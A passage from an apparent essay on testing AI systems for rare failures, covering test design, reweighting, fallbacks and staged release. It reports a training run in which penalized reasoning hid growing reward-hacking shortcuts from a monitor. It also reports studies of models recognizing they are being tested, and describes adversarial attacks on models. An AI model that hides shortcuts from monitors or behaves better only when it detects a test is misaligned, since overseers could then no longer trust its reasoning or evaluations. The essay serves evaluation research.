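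A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it may have covered the wrong kinds of input or stopped too early. Tramèr and Boneh's network for handwritten digits seemed safe from attack until someone tried another type of attack. A developer can therefore trust a clean result more if several teams have searched in different ways, but no number of such searches gives a bound on the failure rate like 3/n.

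### When a test becomes part of training

A test measures how a system copes with unfamiliar cases only if the system hasn't been optimized for them. Once developers train on the test cases, or repeatedly use scores on them to choose among versions of a system, those cases become part of what the system is designed to handle. HOT predicts that the system will perform well on them, however it performs on other cases. KataGo's developer trained it on positions from one successful attack and nearly eliminated that attack, but a new adversary soon won most of its games against KataGo.

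The same can happen to a monitor, as Google found by accident. Many developers check a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. This works only if the shortcuts appear in the reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

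| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms in the reasoning that refer to shortcuts | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions give a fair count, the number of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty was probably the cause. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

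A model can also learn to recognize tests it has never seen. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for replayed conversations was similar to that for real ones, which is another reason to use them for testing.

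Models sometimes mention that they may be in a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Mentioning a test doesn't prove that the model behaved differently because of it. But the 3/n bound assumes that a model treats a test as it would treat real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, finding no failures in recognizable tests puts no limit on its failure rate elsewhere.

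Testers can remove some of the clues. This is difficult for software agents because testers have to invent realistic results for the files an agent reads and the commands it runs. Williams and colleagues had one model simulate these results and another try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original session, the matching code and records of earlier commands, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

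### Tests that HOT suggests

Carlson and Doyle exposed the weaknesses of their forest by changing where sparks land and damaging firebreaks, and compared it with a randomly planted forest. Each step has a counterpart in testing AI systems.

Changing how often each kind of case occurs is the easiest test to run. Testers sort the cases into kinds, measure the error rate on each, and recalculate the average error rate for a different mix. The invented example below supposes that the two less common kinds become five times as common.

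| Kind of case | Original share | Changed share | Errors, heavily optimized system | Errors, lightly optimized system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| B | 9% | 45% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Average, original shares | | | 1.75% | 2.26% |
| Average, changed shares | | | 4.75% | 3.30% |

The heavily optimized system would do better on an ordinary test, but the other system does better in the recalculation. The recalculation requires no new kinds of case, only enough examples of each. A random test of 10,000 cases would contain about 100 of kind C, so the 40% error rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. With 3,000 cases of each kind, the uncertainty falls below 2 points. Choosing the kinds is harder, because no label identified the patients whom Salaudeen and colleagues found to be worse off.

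Reweighting covers only the kinds of cases that testers have thought of and collected. To imitate a shock that nobody foresaw, developers can leave a whole kind of disturbance out of the training data and then test on it, as the weather researchers did when they trained a model without strong cyclones. The usual practice of holding back random examples doesn't achieve this. Retraining a frontier model for each omitted kind would be far too expensive, but developers can run the test with smaller models or during fine-tuning. They must also keep the omitted kind out of every later round of training, or the test stops working.

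Developers can test a system's sensitivity to internal flaws by deliberately damaging it. In a language model, they can change individual weights or add noise to all of them. Random damage will almost never hit a super weight, so the most informative tests remove the parts that carry the largest signals. In a larger system, the parts to remove include everything the model relies on, such as its search tool, its memory or the staff who answer its requests for help. Although Waymo's cars could cross a dark junction, a test in which they all asked for help at once would have revealed the staff shortage before the power cut.

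These tests can assess the causal claim only if developers also run them on a less optimized version. Developers of large models usually save copies during training, so the comparison requires only more testing. They should compare the absolute error rate on rare cases, not the gap between common and rare ones. If that rate starts to rise while the average error rate still falls, as losses from rare germs did in the simulated immune system, developers can release an earlier copy or change the objective. They can make the same comparison between a compressed model and the full-sized original.

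### Can tests cover the unforeseen?

All these tests use disturbances that somebody chose, so they cannot include a shock that nobody has imagined. Holding out a known kind of disturbance only approximates such a shock. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own method. If a new model can do things that the old one could not, old conversations may never prompt it to do them, and reweighting the sample will not help.

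A test can still be useful for comparing systems even if it doesn't contain the shock that eventually arrives. In experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, the image classifiers that did best on one collection of photographs usually also did best on others. Williams and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern for language models. They replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. In 63.9% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more in actual use, where guessing would be right half the time. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Because WildChat is public, outside researchers could run such a test without access to a company's records.

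Rankings can still mislead, especially about the rarest failures. When Angell and colleagues gave each harmful request only a few tries, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B. After about 1,000 tries per request, the order reversed. A better average can also hide worse results for some hospitals or patients, as in the tumour slide and chest X-ray examples described earlier. Even a reliable ranking only identifies the safer of two systems, and both may be too dangerous to release.

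### Designing for failures that tests miss

Testing will always miss some failures, but developers can make those failures less harmful, for example by stopping short of peak performance. Newman and colleagues showed that the forester could avoid the largest fires by accepting a slightly lower yield. The curve for overoptimized rewards also suggests that stopping a little early sacrifices little performance. By that formula, a developer who stops at 80% of the best distance still gets about 98% of the possible gain. Nearly all smooth curves are flat around their peak, so the last few points of average performance take a lot of optimization. That extra optimization isn't worth doing when it also harms performance on rare inputs.

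A fallback is a simpler mode that takes over when the main system meets something unfamiliar. For example, a car can pull over, or a software agent can stop and ask. The fallback should still work when many copies of the system need it at once, because a rare shock will often reach all of them together. It should also work differently from the system it replaces, unlike the backup computer on Ariane 5.

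Using several different systems has a similar purpose, and the benefit depends on how different they really are. If two systems each fail in 1% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail together in only 0.01% of cases. In general, the probability of a joint failure is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the figure to 0.11%, about 11 times as high. Systems that learned from the same data may well have a higher correlation than that. The version of KataGo with a different network design still fell for the ring attack, and forecasting models from unrelated developers all became less reliable in the pandemic.

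Releasing a system in stages limits the harm from any remaining failures. If the first n uses produce no failure, the 3/n bound implies that the next n uses will produce no more than about three on average. A developer who doubles the total number of uses at each stage therefore risks up to about three failures per stage on average, while one who multiplies the total by ten adds 9n uses and risks up to about 27. Staged release helps only if someone notices the failures and if the early users resemble the later ones. Attackers may also wait until a system is widespread enough to be worth attacking. If even one failure would be unacceptable, a developer can't wait for the first one to occur. Jones and colleagues suggest instead tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, which could show a developer that a dangerous failure is becoming likely before it happens.
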